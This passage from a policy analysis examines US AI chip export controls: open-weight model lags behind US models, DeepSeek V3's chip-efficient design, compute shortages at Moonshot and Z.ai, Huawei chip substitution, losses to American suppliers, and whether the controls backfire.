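The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers tune for tests they can see. The lag had been even longer in cybersecurity, which matters more than most subjects for the controls' military aim. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

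Score gaps are even harder to interpret than time lags. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported. In September, Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in its index, and American companies released stronger models. The latest scores were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

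None of these numbers measures the effect of the controls, because that depends on where Chinese models would have been without them. A three-month lag means the controls delayed China's best models by four months if they would otherwise have led by a month, but not at all if they would have been three months behind anyway. A year's lag would also be hard to attribute to the controls, since American companies have more money and had a head start. The comparisons also leave out private models, which both sides may have had for months.

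### What DeepSeek's models showed

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on a composite of tests by SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The company estimated that renting the chips for the final training run would have cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

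DeepSeek's engineers had designed V3 around their chips, according to their technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves a lot of arithmetic. The engineers also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers and set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips, since slow connections were the H800's main weakness. R1, which followed in January 2025, added reasoning to the V3 base model.

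Critics of the controls took this as proof that scarcity had made Chinese engineers better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article from that month arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with limited compute.

Supporters of the controls replied that V3 was roughly on the existing trend of falling costs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued this in January 2025 and concluded that the controls mattered more than before. Supporters could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

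V3 is good evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly set, because they let DeepSeek buy chips that were adequate for training a leading model of the time. It provides little evidence about the 2023 rule, which stopped sales of the H800. It also doesn't show that scarcity helped DeepSeek overall. The company found clever ways around slow connections between chips, but with H100s its engineers might have used that time to build a better model.

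### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Complaints became much more specific after the rental rule of November 2026. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses overseas compute entirely, the person said, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or longer. The person added that capacity in China could not fill the gap, and estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for compute in Europe, although the American rule applies there too.

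Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule is unlikely to have caused the first delay, because it only took effect on 19 November and gave existing data-centre operators time to get a licence. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like a model about three or four times as large.

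The two obstacles arrived together, so it would be difficult to attribute a longer lag in 2027 to either one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, mainly if the safeguards work. According to the Reuters report, Moonshot has already responded to the safeguards by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

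In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined effect a "total lockdown" in the short term. Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed much less of an effect. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, said very few of them train their own specialised models, and those that do don't need very powerful chips.

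The shortage also affects hiring. Qian writes that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try out ideas because compute is scarce, and that they earn roughly an eighth of what American laboratories pay.

The people who gave these accounts have a stake in them. A developer that is late with a model may prefer to blame US export controls, and one that wants help from the Chinese government has reason to call the shortage severe. Moonshot's forecast can still be checked, because its last three major releases came six months apart, which means Kimi K4 would normally be due in January 2027.

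### Chinese chips and tools

Chinese companies have made the most progress replacing Nvidia chips in running models for users. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's new Rubin chip does more than 17 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but its memory is only about five times as fast. Huawei is therefore less far behind in work that depends most on memory speed.

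Training is harder, and until recently Chinese developers largely preferred Nvidia's chips for it, but that is changing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. If models from either company come close to the best American ones, that will be much stronger evidence of substitution than any market-share figure.

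Nvidia's CUDA software platform has tied developers to the company as much as its hardware has, because they wrote their programs for it. DeepSeek is rewriting its libraries for CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative. Zhang Yi, founder of the research company iiMedia, told The Korea Times that the shift will become "irreversible" once domestic hardware and software work together. That may be too strong, because a company that has adapted its software to Huawei's chips can keep supporting Nvidia's, and would probably buy both if it could.

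Chinese toolmakers have also gained market share at home. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers accounted for over a quarter of chipmaking-tool sales in China in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021, according to Hindustan Times. The figure covers tools for all kinds of chips, so it doesn't show how well the local machines work in advanced factories. Chinese chips and tools are replacing foreign ones in a market that is short of both.

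### What American suppliers lost

The most careful study of the cost to American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere. They collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from the Entity List and two similar American lists. They then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied them, and compared these suppliers with unaffected ones of similar size in the same industry.

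When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5% beyond what the researchers would otherwise have expected. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value and all of them together lost $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers:

130,000 ÷ 857 ≈ 152

The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar companies, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

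The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended, but they also dropped other Chinese customers, probably for fear that those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years they did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. Meanwhile, the listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers in third countries earned more revenue. This direct evidence of backfill supports the American argument that allies need to adopt matching controls.

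The study covers listings of many kinds of companies since the late 1990s, and its data end soon after the first AI chip rule. It counts only private losses, but it cites a model by other economists in which broad semiconductor restrictions could leave the United States better off overall, even though American companies lose.

*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

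Nvidia's losses are the clearest case for AI chips. When the government stopped unlicensed H20 sales in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for chips and parts it could no longer sell. It then forecast that the restriction would remove $8 billion of sales from the next quarter, a figure that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also reports. Nvidia still expected revenue of $45 billion for that quarter, so the loss came to about 15% of what it could otherwise have earned:

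8 ÷ (45 + 8) ≈ 15%

That large loss probably overstates the lasting cost of the controls, because Nvidia had built the H20s for China and couldn't easily sell them elsewhere. Over time, it could use its share of TSMC's capacity to make other chips, which American buyers were waiting for.

### Effects on research

Lost sales could do more lasting harm if they leave companies with less money for research. Researchers at CSIS made this argument in 2024, and added that Chinese customers were redesigning their products to avoid American parts. Another CSIS study that year examined thirty companies and found no negative effect on innovation, which is consistent with the New York Fed researchers' result on investment. But two years is a short time in chip research, and booming demand for AI chips may have hidden any harm.

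Losing Chinese sales may hurt toolmakers more than Nvidia, because those sales help pay for the research that keeps toolmakers ahead of Chinese competitors. A ban on most DUV machines would test whether this is true, since it would remove many of those sales at once.

Patents show how the wider technology dispute has affected the flow of knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent filings before and after American technology restrictions, in affected fields and in others. American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the affected fields. Filings there by Chinese and other foreign applicants did not fall significantly.

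A patent protects a product in a particular market, so an American company that cannot sell in China has little reason to file there. The drop in filings therefore probably reflects lost business more than a fall in American invention. It also leaves Chinese inventors with fewer published patents from which to learn how the technology works.

### Do the controls backfire?

To say that the controls backfire is to claim both that they make China's chip industry grow faster than it otherwise would and that the United States ends up worse off as a result.

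There is good evidence that the controls push Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers. The New York Fed study found that companies turned to Chinese suppliers after BIS listed them, and its design makes it hard to attribute this to a general trend. Bob Chen described the latest restrictions as a "huge boost" that made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. Hindustan Times expects the MATCH Act to have the same effect. It quotes a lithography specialist who thinks that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese competitor could hire its local staff and take the machines apart.

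The usual reply is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, long before the controls on AI chips. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, found a similar pattern in science. They matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers and identified which countries had produced them. China's share rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, a year before the first AI chip rule.

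The study concerns ideas, however, and a Chinese engineer who works entirely from Chinese papers can still need a Dutch machine. High-performance computing was also one of three sensitive fields in which American science was still slightly ahead. The reply also explains the government's aims better than it explains companies' behaviour. Beijing had subsidised chips for years, but Chinese AI developers kept buying from Nvidia. They began to switch seriously once they could no longer count on American chips, although Beijing was also pressing them to buy domestic ones, so the two causes are hard to separate.

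The controls have probably sped up China's chip industry to some extent. Whether that leaves the United States worse off depends on timing. Suppose China would make all the AI chips it needs by 2034 with the controls and by 2040 without them. Chinese developers would have less compute than they want from 2026 to 2034, but from 2034 to 2040 the United States would have lost a large market and the power to cut off supply. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI before 2034 will accept that exchange, while someone who expects a long commercial rivalry, in which AI spreads slowly through the economy, has much more reason to reject it.

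The backfire claim would be weaker if Chinese toolmakers had gained market share just as quickly in machines that no government controls, since the controls could not then explain the gains. It would also be weaker if Chinese chip production stayed far behind demand into the 2030s, because a faster-growing industry does little harm to the United States if it still can't supply China's developers.

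The case for delay would look weak if Moonshot released a competitive Kimi K4 in January 2027 after losing its overseas compute, or if Alibaba matched the American frontier with a model trained on its own chips. A six-month slip would support the case, unless the safeguards against distillation caused the slip.

The natural way to test the argument that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway would be to offer China a reliable supply of good chips and see whether it kept refusing them. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is not a fair test, because after four years of reversals in American policy, Chinese officials had little reason to think the supply would last.
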